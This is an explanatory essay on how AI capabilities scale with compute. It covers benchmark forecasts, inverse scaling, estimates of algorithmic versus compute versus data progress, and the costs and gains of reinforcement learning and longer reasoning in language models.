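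The Apple runs also stopped at about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's compute, and included no post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead studied finished models, combining published results for about 5,000 models with new tests of more than 2,000 others. For each of six benchmarks, it estimated the score that only the best 2 percent of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. The estimated score rises with the logarithm of compute and levels off at a ceiling. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the estimates are as follows.

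| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 83% |
| BBH | difficult BIG-Bench tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge of many subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | hard competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | advanced science | 42% |

To test whether the curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and compared them with models from the next. If the curves held, about 98 percent of the newer models would fall below them, and on four of the six benchmarks the actual share was within 2 percentage points of that. In mathematics, and to a lesser extent in following instructions, more newer models than expected scored above the old curve.

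This test is less demanding than it sounds because it measures how many models fall below the curve, not how far the predicted scores are from the real ones. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the curve missed the intended share by 2.2 points, but a flat line that ignored compute missed it by only 3.6. The test also covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used. It shows that the relation between compute and the best scores was fairly stable for a few months at a time, but not that it would hold for a much larger model.

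Such a forecast can go out of date quickly, especially in mathematics. Among models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3 percent for the earliest models to 94 percent for the latest, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15 to 52 percent. Some of the improvement came from extra compute, because developers now train models of a given size on much more text. But post-training also matters more in mathematics. Models with only pretraining score close to the best attainable on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH. Forecasts based on pretraining compute are therefore more reliable for knowledge than for mathematical reasoning.

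### When larger models did worse

On some tasks, more compute made models worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find such tasks, with a top prize of $100,000. The organizers tested the entries on models trained with between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Of 99 submissions, 11 won a third prize of $5,000, and none met the criteria for a higher one. The winning tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the official answers at least 98 percent of the time.

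In one task, models had to repeat a sentence that contained a spelling mistake. Larger models corrected the mistake more often, apparently because they had learned more firmly what normal sentences look like. In another, Hindsight Neglect, models had to say whether somebody had been right to take a bet. Taking a bet with a 90 percent chance of losing $100 and a 10 percent chance of winning $10 is a mistake even if the person happens to win. In the examples given to the model, however, every good bet had won and every bad one had lost, and larger models tended to judge the bet they were asked about by its result. McKenzie and colleagues attributed the results on the other winning tasks to similar causes, such as copying bad reasoning from the training text or doing an easier task that resembled the real one.

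Many of these trends later reversed. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest, on the 11 tasks. As model size increased, performance still got worse on four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and improved throughout on one. They suggested that small models guess, medium-sized models learn an easier but wrong task, and only large models can ignore the wrong task and do the right one. GPT-4 later reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect.

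The recovery was often incomplete. On several tasks PaLM's largest version was still no better than its smallest, and McKenzie and colleagues show GPT-4 correcting a spelling mistake that it should have repeated. Changing the prompt also helped, and took less computing power than training a larger model. One worked example in the prompt stopped the steady decline on the remaining four tasks. When the example included written reasoning, PaLM got almost every question right on one of the logic tasks, whatever its size.

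Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse, as it did on a task where the model should ignore instructions hidden in its input. When a trend reverses in either direction, extrapolating from small models gives the wrong direction for larger ones. More compute can also hurt while a model is answering. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks built so that accuracy falls when models reason for longer.

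### How far the predictions reach

Loss is the easiest quantity to predict, because it averages over a huge number of tokens and gives partial credit for each. Even so, accurate predictions require thorough small experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings for each model size, and the law became accurate only with 256. They warn that small errors in the fitted curve still grow when researchers extend it to larger models.

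Forecasts of more useful quantities have covered much smaller increases in compute. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models with a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its pass rate on selected programming problems from models with a thousandth. Apple forecast results on general benchmarks at up to 6.7 times the compute of the runs used to make the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues, who included post-training, tested their curves only on amounts of compute that earlier models had already reached. Performance on familiar benchmarks is therefore predictable over small increases in compute if the data and methods stay the same and the small models already show some ability.

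None of these studies predicts how well a model will do a job, and test scores can be a poor guide to that. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 in the bottom tenth. Yet when OpenAI had people compare the two models' responses to about 5,000 user prompts, they preferred GPT-4's only 70 percent of the time. Both models could probably handle many of those prompts well enough. To predict success at longer work, a developer would need three numbers that a scaling law for loss doesn't provide: how often the model makes a mistake at each step, how many steps the job has, and how many of the mistakes somebody will catch.

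## Measuring the shares of compute, algorithms and data

A better algorithm and a bigger computer can both lower a model's loss. To compare them, researchers ask how much extra compute would have brought the same improvement as the algorithm. The answer is the algorithm's compute-equivalent gain:

gain = compute the old method needs / compute the new method needs, for equal performance

If the old method needs 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 5. Multiplying a training run's actual compute by this gain gives its effective compute, the amount the old method would have needed to match it. Better training data can also have a compute-equivalent gain, and many estimates combine algorithms and data as "software".

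Some researchers estimate the gain from better algorithms by comparing how much compute published models from different years needed to reach the same performance. Others train models with and without a particular improvement and compare their performance. The first method measures progress in the models people actually built, but those models differ from one another in many ways at once. Experiments can isolate the effect of a single change, but few researchers can afford to run them at the scale of the leading models.

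### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown trained public versions of image networks that came after AlexNet until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. They calculated the compute each network used by multiplying the operations per picture by the number of pictures processed. The best network in 2019, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the pictures and used half as many operations per pass. The compute required had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the same computation 11 times cheaper over the seven years between the two networks.

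The figure of 44 depends on details of the method. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient. AlexNet was close to its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. If training had stopped there, the figure would have been 30.

A more serious limitation is that the measurement starts with AlexNet and so leaves out AlexNet's own contribution. Hernandez and Brown think the ideas behind a new ability often save far more compute than later refinements do. For example, they suggest that enlarging DQN, an earlier game-playing network, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute. They therefore consider the factor of 44 an underestimate of algorithmic progress. On the other hand, they studied tasks that had attracted heavy investment and on which everyone agreed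 progress had been large.

Some newer methods help even at very small scale. Ho and colleagues mention that Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit-reading network and cut its errors by 60 percent using modern methods.

Hernandez and Brown also combined their result with OpenAI's figures for compute. From 2012 to 2018, the compute used in the largest experiments grew 300,000-fold and algorithmic efficiency grew 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. Measured in powers of ten, compute accounted for 80 percent of that growth. If compute had grown at the more typical rate of 4.3-fold a year, its share would be 73 percent.

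### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues worked from published results, using about 230 language models tested on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They started from the Chinchilla formula and assumed that each year's models behave as if they had more parameters and more training text than they really do:

loss = A / (N × e<sup>gt</sup>)<sup>α</sup> + B / (D × e<sup>ht</sup>)<sup>β</sup>

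Here t is the number of years since a starting date, and g and h are the yearly rates at which methods improve the use of parameters and of text. Their main version leaves out the irreducible loss, which they could not estimate well from their data. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss.

They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months. The 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023 comes from this rate, and compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. The interval is too wide to narrow down compute's share much. If the requirement halved every 22 months, the gain over nine years would be only 30-fold, and compute's share, measured in powers of ten, would be 80 percent. If it halved every 2 months, the gain would be about 10<sup>16</sup>-fold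 and compute's share 27 percent. Compute has the larger share if the halving time is longer than about 5.4 months.

Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest rates, and they did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data. They also tried a more direct method, comparing the compute of models that reached nearly the same loss in different years. Two such comparisons gave halving times of 12 and 17 months, which would bring gains of about 600-fold and 90-fold over nine years. Each comparison used only a handful of models, so Ho and colleagues did not rely on these results.

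They divided up the improvement in the models' predictions by averaging each input's contribution over every possible order of the inputs. The table shows some of the results, which they describe as illustrative.

| From | To | Larger models | More text | Better use of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 83% | 0% | 18% |
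| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |

Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the first two columns of percentages add up to the share of scaling. That share rises over time. But the second row is hard to believe, because it attributes only 18 percent of the improvement to better methods during the biggest change of design in the period. The formula assumes that methods improve smoothly every year, so it can't capture a sudden advance. When Ho and colleagues added a separate term for transformers, they estimated the transformer's gain at 9.6, with an interval of 4.3 to 34.5.

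### Whitfill's objection

The formula also assumes that everyone who trained a model in a given year had equally good methods. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this could distort the result in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most text, their models have a low loss for both reasons. But the formula includes only the amount of text and the year, so it attributes some of the effect of better methods to text and underestimates progress in methods. If the best laboratories instead use less text because their methods are so good, text looks almost useless and the formula overestimates progress in methods.

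The small exponent for text suggests that the estimated rate of progress is too high. Ho and colleagues' data gave an exponent of about 0.04, compared with about 0.37 in experiments that kept the method fixed. The estimated rate is the yearly improvement in loss divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. At a ninth of the rate, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold.

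That correction is probably too large. Whitfill calls it a first pass and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their sample. They also directly compared models with nearly equal loss, without using the exponent, and still found that compute requirements halved every 12 to 17 months.

Whitfill also simulated the problem with the real dataset sizes and dates. In simulations where methods improved by 45 percent a year, the estimate was 16.5 percent if good methods and large datasets had a moderate positive correlation, and 93 percent if they had an equally strong negative one. Nobody knows the real correlation, and Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers choose the compute and the algorithms themselves.

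### Testing one change at a time

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained small models based on GPT-2 with and without several well-known improvements. Three of them together gave a gain of about 3.5: layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range; rotary encoding, which represents each token's position in the text; and FlashAttention, a faster way to organise part of a transformer's calculation on a chip. FlashAttention saves time but not arithmetic, so it adds nothing to a gain counted strictly in FLOP. Some of the other changes made the smallest models worse and had little net effect in larger ones. One of these, multi-query attention, reduces the memory that a transformer needs, which matters little until the model is large.

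*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports more tests of this kind, on a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues replaced its modern parts with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed.

| Modern part | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each step of the network instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.44× |
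| SwiGLU, a newer rule for the output of artificial neurons | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

The combined gain from these changes is smaller than the product of their separate gains. Multiplying the separate gains from four of the changes gives 3.55, but the team measured a gain of only 1.33 when it reversed all four at once. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplying the separate estimates gives 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car would run worse than a real Model T because the old engine doesn't suit the other parts, so the test would exaggerate how much the modern engine had contributed. Adding up the gains that inventors report for their own improvements probably exaggerates progress for the same reason.

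The team then included estimates from other research for improvements they had not tested. They allowed a factor of 3 for better datasets, 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. The combined factor was about 76, which is 290 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000.

### LSTMs against transformers

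Small experiments can miss most of the gain if an improvement helps more at larger scale. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and modern transformers of many sizes. The loss above an assumed floor of 1.9 followed a power law in compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTMs and 0.093 for the transformers.

A small difference in exponents has large consequences. Suppose the loss above the floor is A/C<sup>a</sup> for the old method and B/C<sup>b</sup> for the new one, with b larger than a. If the old method uses compute C and the new one matches it with G times less, then

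A / C<sup>a</sup> = B / (C/G)<sup>b</sup>

and solving for the gain G gives

G = (A/B)<sup>1/b</sup> × C<sup>1 − a/b</sup>

If the exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale. With the measured exponents the power is 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

It grows faster when measured against the transformer's compute, as C<sup>b/a − 1</sup>, because a transformer with ten times the compute improves as much as an LSTM with 24 times the compute. The gain therefore rises 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase. Gundlach and colleagues' totals use this second measure. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for a leading model in 2023:

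| Change | Gain | Share in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two scale-dependent improvements account for 88 percent of the total. An earlier version of the paper gave a larger total, 6,930×. The current total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure, and the paper suggests that data selection, tokenisation or many small innovations could explain the difference.

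The weakness of this total is that it depends on extending the LSTM curve over about five powers of ten, because the experiments stopped below 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25 percent either way, keeping the loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent improvements still accounted for most of the total.

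Other choices could also have affected the result. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have had a steeper curve. The experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, which probably favoured the LSTM, since Kaplan's team found that LSTMs fall behind on the later tokens of a passage. The gain from Chinchilla's rule was calculated from Hoffmann's original formula, whose constants Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected.

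Translation systems offer a check at larger scale. In Sanderson and colleagues' comparison, the original transformer of 2017 used 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP to match an older kind of system that had used 7.7 × 10<sup>19</sup>, a 23-fold gain. A larger version used 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and did about as well as a system that had used 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup>, a 52-fold gain. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain over an LSTM-based translation system of 2014. The tasks and rival systems differ, and the rival in the second comparison combined several models, which increased its compute. But gains this large, at 30 to several hundred times the compute of the largest LSTM experiments, fit an advantage that grows with scale better than a constant one of about 8-fold.

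### How much came from better data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effect of better data from that of better algorithms for the years 2019 to 2025, which neither Ho's formula nor Gundlach's experiments do. For each year they chose a public collection of text and a published recipe for building and training a model. They then trained models using combinations of recipes and texts from different years, with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Because a model's loss depends on the text, they instead compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

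At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, six years of better data gave a gain of 12.0 and six years of better models a gain of 3.7. The two hardly depended on each other, since adding their separate effects explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. Multiplied together, they give a gain of about 44, of which data supplied two-thirds on a logarithmic scale. The oldest dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest came from much larger collections of web pages, which its makers had filtered with a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

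The comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the improvement that matters most in Gundlach and colleagues' account. Patel and Han also give reasons why data may matter less in large models. Poor text takes up capacity that a small model needs for something useful. A large model has capacity to spare but needs far more text. If its developer filters the text strictly, so little remains that the model has to be trained on the same pages dozens of times, which can be worse than training it on more pages of lower quality.

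They also think compute-equivalent gain is the wrong way to judge much of the work on models, because the main purpose of that work was often to make larger training runs possible. In a big network, corrections can grow out of control, memory can run out and training can become far too slow. A technique that prevents such problems might show no gain at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, although a run at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would fail without it.

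*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a rougher estimate for the same period. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and Karpathy later matched its performance with a model called nanochat for $73, about 600 times less. The post suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. Data is the largest software factor in this breakdown, but the four numbers are guesses chosen to multiply to 600.

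### Does compute have the largest share?

Published estimates of software progress in pretraining range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho gives a best guess of about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Unlike the studies above, his guess also covers post-training. Ho says it might change from day to day, and he finds it strange that it implies a gain of almost a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have similar basic designs. He thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements explain much of this gain, but he isn't sure they explain all of it. A comparison that relies on fewer assumptions implies a lower rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. In that comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better on the MMLU test than GPT-3, which used the same training compute.

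The table compares these estimates with the growth in training compute of leading models, about 4.2-fold a year. The last column gives compute's share of the growth in effective compute, with growth measured in powers of ten.

| Source | What it covers | Software gain per year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 73% |
| Patel and Han | small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.9× | 69% |
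| Gundlach and colleagues | language models, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 66% |
| Ho and colleagues | language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 58% |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | language models, with post-training | 10× (2× to 50×) | 38% (67% to 27%) |

Compute has the largest share in every row except the last. Its share falls below half if software improves more than 4.2-fold a year, a rate well within the uncertainty of the two largest estimates. Compute therefore probably has the largest share in pretraining, but it may not in the whole process by which companies now produce a finished model.

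However, the claim compares compute with each other input separately, and software includes at least two, data and algorithms. If data supplied two-thirds of a 10-fold yearly software gain, as in Patel and Han's experiment, it would contribute about 4.5-fold a year, close to compute's 4.2-fold, and algorithms would contribute 2.2-fold. This calculation applies a ratio from small pretraining runs to a guess about much larger models, so it shows only that the ranking is uncertain.

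The evidence is weaker in image recognition. Ho and colleagues summarise Erdil and Besiroglu's results as attributing 25 to 70 percent of progress to algorithms, 30 to 55 percent to compute and 10 to 30 percent to data. These ranges overlap too much to show whether compute or algorithms contributed more.

### Who gets the credit for an idea that pays only at scale

If an algorithmic improvement helps more at larger scale, part of the progress depends on both the improvement and the extra compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the algorithmic progress they studied might be worth only about a 20-fold increase in compute at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, compared with a 3,360-fold increase at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. If a developer moves from the old methods at the smaller scale to the new methods at the larger one, compute grows 1.3 million-fold, and effective compute grows by 3,360 times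 that factor.

If the developer changes the methods first, the new methods bring a 20-fold gain, and the later increase in compute gets credit for the rest. Measured in powers of ten, algorithms then account for 13 percent of the total gain and compute for 87 percent. If the developer increases compute first, the new methods bring the full 3,360-fold gain, and algorithms account for 37 percent. The part that depends on the order is a factor of 168, or 23 percent of the total. Splitting it equally between algorithms and compute gives compute about 75 percent.

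Splitting the disputed part equally between the transformer and compute is a reasonable way to divide up past progress, because neither would have produced that part alone. But an estimate of how much progress would have been lost if computers had stopped improving should include the whole disputed part, and so should an estimate of the loss without the transformer. Because both estimates count the same part, they can add up to more than the total progress.

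More of the gain may depend on scale than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. They treated mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one estimate of 7-fold at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and another of 20-fold at 10<sup>20</sup>, both growing with compute. Josephson, who worked on Sanderson and colleagues' study, thinks that improvements whose benefit grows with compute account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain (*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, 2025). That figure relies largely on gains reported in separate papers, which may be smaller when the improvements are combined. Some improvements become less useful as compute grows. Forethought describes research in which filtering the training text helped with little compute but became harmful with enough of it.

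Scale-dependence can also make a single invention look like years of steady progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example in which developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only make their models bigger. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold by 2025, a comparison with LSTMs shows algorithms improving by about 39 percent a year, even though they haven't changed since the switch. Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect in their figures. The efficiency of a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models rises by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs. It doesn't rise when measured against ordinary transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every size.

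Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this distortion is small if developers measure often. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to match the new model, so the 2026 algorithms appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of the extra compute, the company would train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the old algorithms need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold. Waiting until compute has grown a thousandfold could make a 1.1-fold gain look like a 4-fold one.

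The exponents for LSTMs and transformers lead to a similar result. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, comparing the two one year after the switch exaggerates the transformer's initial gain by a factor of about 1.7, and comparing them five years after it exaggerates the gain by a factor of about 16. A company that compares each year's methods with the previous year's would soon be comparing transformers with transformers, and the exaggeration would stop growing. Its records would then show the transformer's increasing advantage as a better return on compute, so when measurements are frequent, most of the disputed credit goes to compute.

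Davidson guesses that the rumoured figures of 10-fold gains a year at AI companies are based on frequent comparisons of this kind. If so, scale-dependence explains little of the gains, and software may now be improving faster than compute is growing. Davidson has asked the companies to publish the comparisons that would settle the question.

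## Gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Most estimates of compute's share of progress cover only pretraining. Since 2024, developers have also spent large amounts of compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the results, and on having models write out long reasoning as they answer.

### How models learn from checked answers

For this kind of training, a developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a numerical answer or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model tries each problem several times, and the attempts differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. The program grades each attempt, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

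In a widely used version from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts are right and a right answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 fail, none is better than another, so the model learns nothing from the problem. This training therefore helps only with problems the model can already solve occasionally, and at the start that ability has to come from earlier training.

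Written reasoning lets a model use more compute on a hard question. A language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token, however difficult the question is. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, it uses about 10,000 times as much compute as it would for a one-token answer, and each step can build on earlier ones. Models could already reason in writing when prompted, but they seldom caught their own mistakes. Attempts that include checking succeed more often, so reinforcement learning makes models check their work more often. Developers can then choose between more training and more compute per answer, as Jones did with Hex.

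### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced the first prominent model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. On the AIME, a 15-question math exam for strong American school students, GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems and o1 solved 74 percent. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83 percent, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring program raised it to 93 percent. OpenAI also published two graphs, one for compute used in reinforcement learning and one for compute used in answering. In both, o1's accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The company left the actual amounts of compute off the graphs and explained little about its method.

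In January 2025, DeepSeek published a method for training its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3 to reason without giving it examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded the model only for correct answers and for setting them out in the required format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 71.0 percent on the AIME mathematics exam, up from 15.6 percent before this training. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek had not asked for longer ones. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek used some readable examples and further training to make the finished model, R1.

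By DeepSeek's later figures, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 101,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for training V3. Increasing compute by less than 4 percent had therefore more than quadrupled the score. The gain also depended on the starting model. When DeepSeek used similar reinforcement learning on a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, that model scored only 47 percent. Training it on reasoning written by R1 instead raised its score to 73 percent.

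### Reinforcement learning curves that level off

Khatri and colleagues looked for a scaling law for reinforcement learning in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They measured how often models solved 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. The study took more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), which its authors have since updated. A power law gave unstable fits, so they used an S-shaped curve:

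R = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>)

R is the pass rate after training with compute C, R<sub>0</sub> the pass rate at the start, A the ceiling and B the steepness of the rise. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. For a model that starts at 20 percent and has a ceiling of 60 percent, with B equal to 1, the curve gives these results:

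| Compute, relative to C<sub>mid</sub> | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1× | 23.6% | – |
| 1× | 40.0% | 16.4 points |
| 10× | 56.4% | 16.4 points |
| 100× | 59.6% | 3.2 points |

A pass rate has to level off eventually because it can't exceed 100 percent, but its ceiling can be much lower and depends on the model and the training method. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a large mixture-of-experts model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to match and then overtake a model with 8 billion parameters. A developer whose model is close to its ceiling may therefore gain more from a better pretrained model than from more reinforcement learning.

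The ceiling is hard to see in advance. In the example above, someone who stopped at 10 times C<sub>mid</sub> would have measured two equal gains and might expect a third. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that gains usually level off so late that most developers with limited compute never reach that point. Until then, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted as well as the S-shaped curve. Forecasts were highly reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics and less so in coding and planning. By comparison, OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's pretraining loss covered a ten-thousandfold increase in compute.

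### Ord's argument about cost

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks scaling up reinforcement learning will soon become too expensive. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared the slopes of OpenAI's published graphs and found that accuracy rose about half as fast with reinforcement learning compute as with compute for answering. Matching the gain from 100 times as much compute per answer would then take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. Developers could afford such increases at first because they started from a very small amount. Once they no longer can, Ord expects most further gains from this approach to come from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every answer.

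The essay version, *How well does RL scale*, extends the comparison to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Ord cites Jones and Epoch AI in treating that increase as equivalent to using roughly 1,000 times as much compute per answer. He therefore estimates that a similar step through reinforcement learning would need a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

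This estimate is very sensitive to the exchange rate between training and answering. In Hex, Jones found that ten times the training was worth about 15 times the compute during play. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training is worth a 225-fold increase in answering compute, and squaring 225 gives an increase of about 50,000-fold instead of a millionfold. Either increase would take many years if compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as training compute in general. At 4.2-fold a year, a 50,000-fold increase takes seven and a half years and a millionfold increase nearly ten, compared with about three years for a hundredfold increase in pretraining. Reinforcement learning may soon be limited to that pace, because xAI's presentation of Grok 4 in July 2025 already showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

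Ord also compares how much information a model gets from each kind of training. In pretraining, the model gets a correction for every token it predicts, while in reinforcement learning it may write a million tokens on a long task and then learn only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* concludes that reinforcement learning on such tasks yields about a millionth as much information per FLOP. But a bit about whether a proof works may be far more useful than a bit about which synonym a writer chose. If all bits were equally useful, R1-Zero's improvement with less than 4 percent more compute would be hard to explain.

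Longer reasoning may also be more affordable than Ord fears. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* makes this case, and a comment on it proposes comparing the doubling time of the cost of running models on a set of tasks with the doubling time of the length of tasks they can finish. If cost grows no faster than task length, the models are not becoming more expensive for the amount of work they do. A developer can also pay for the practice once and pass much of the benefit to cheaper models by copying, as DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model showed.

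These replies weaken Ord's argument about running costs more than his argument about training. Nobody has shown that the slopes in OpenAI's graphs were unusual, though the graphs come from one company and cover only a few benchmarks.

### Flat loss and rising scores, 2023 to 2025

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its pretrained models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*), which help separate the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning. The figures were part of a proposal to use loss in shared safety standards. They cover 13 models and were measured on OpenAI's own code, according to an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so the losses are lower than Chinchilla's.

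GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses are equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens for GPT-3.5 and 2.5 for GPT-4. Almost three years later, GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, though it was far more capable.

The clearest comparison comes from Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He responded to OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Faisal reports that Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number (*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026).

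| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score | Trained for long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | no |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | no |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | yes |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | yes |

GPT-4.5, OpenAI's attempt at a much larger pretrained model, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, while o3 scored 22 points higher with almost no change in loss. The best models have recently gained about 17 points a year on Epoch AI's own version of the index, so o3's 22-point gain is more than a year of progress.

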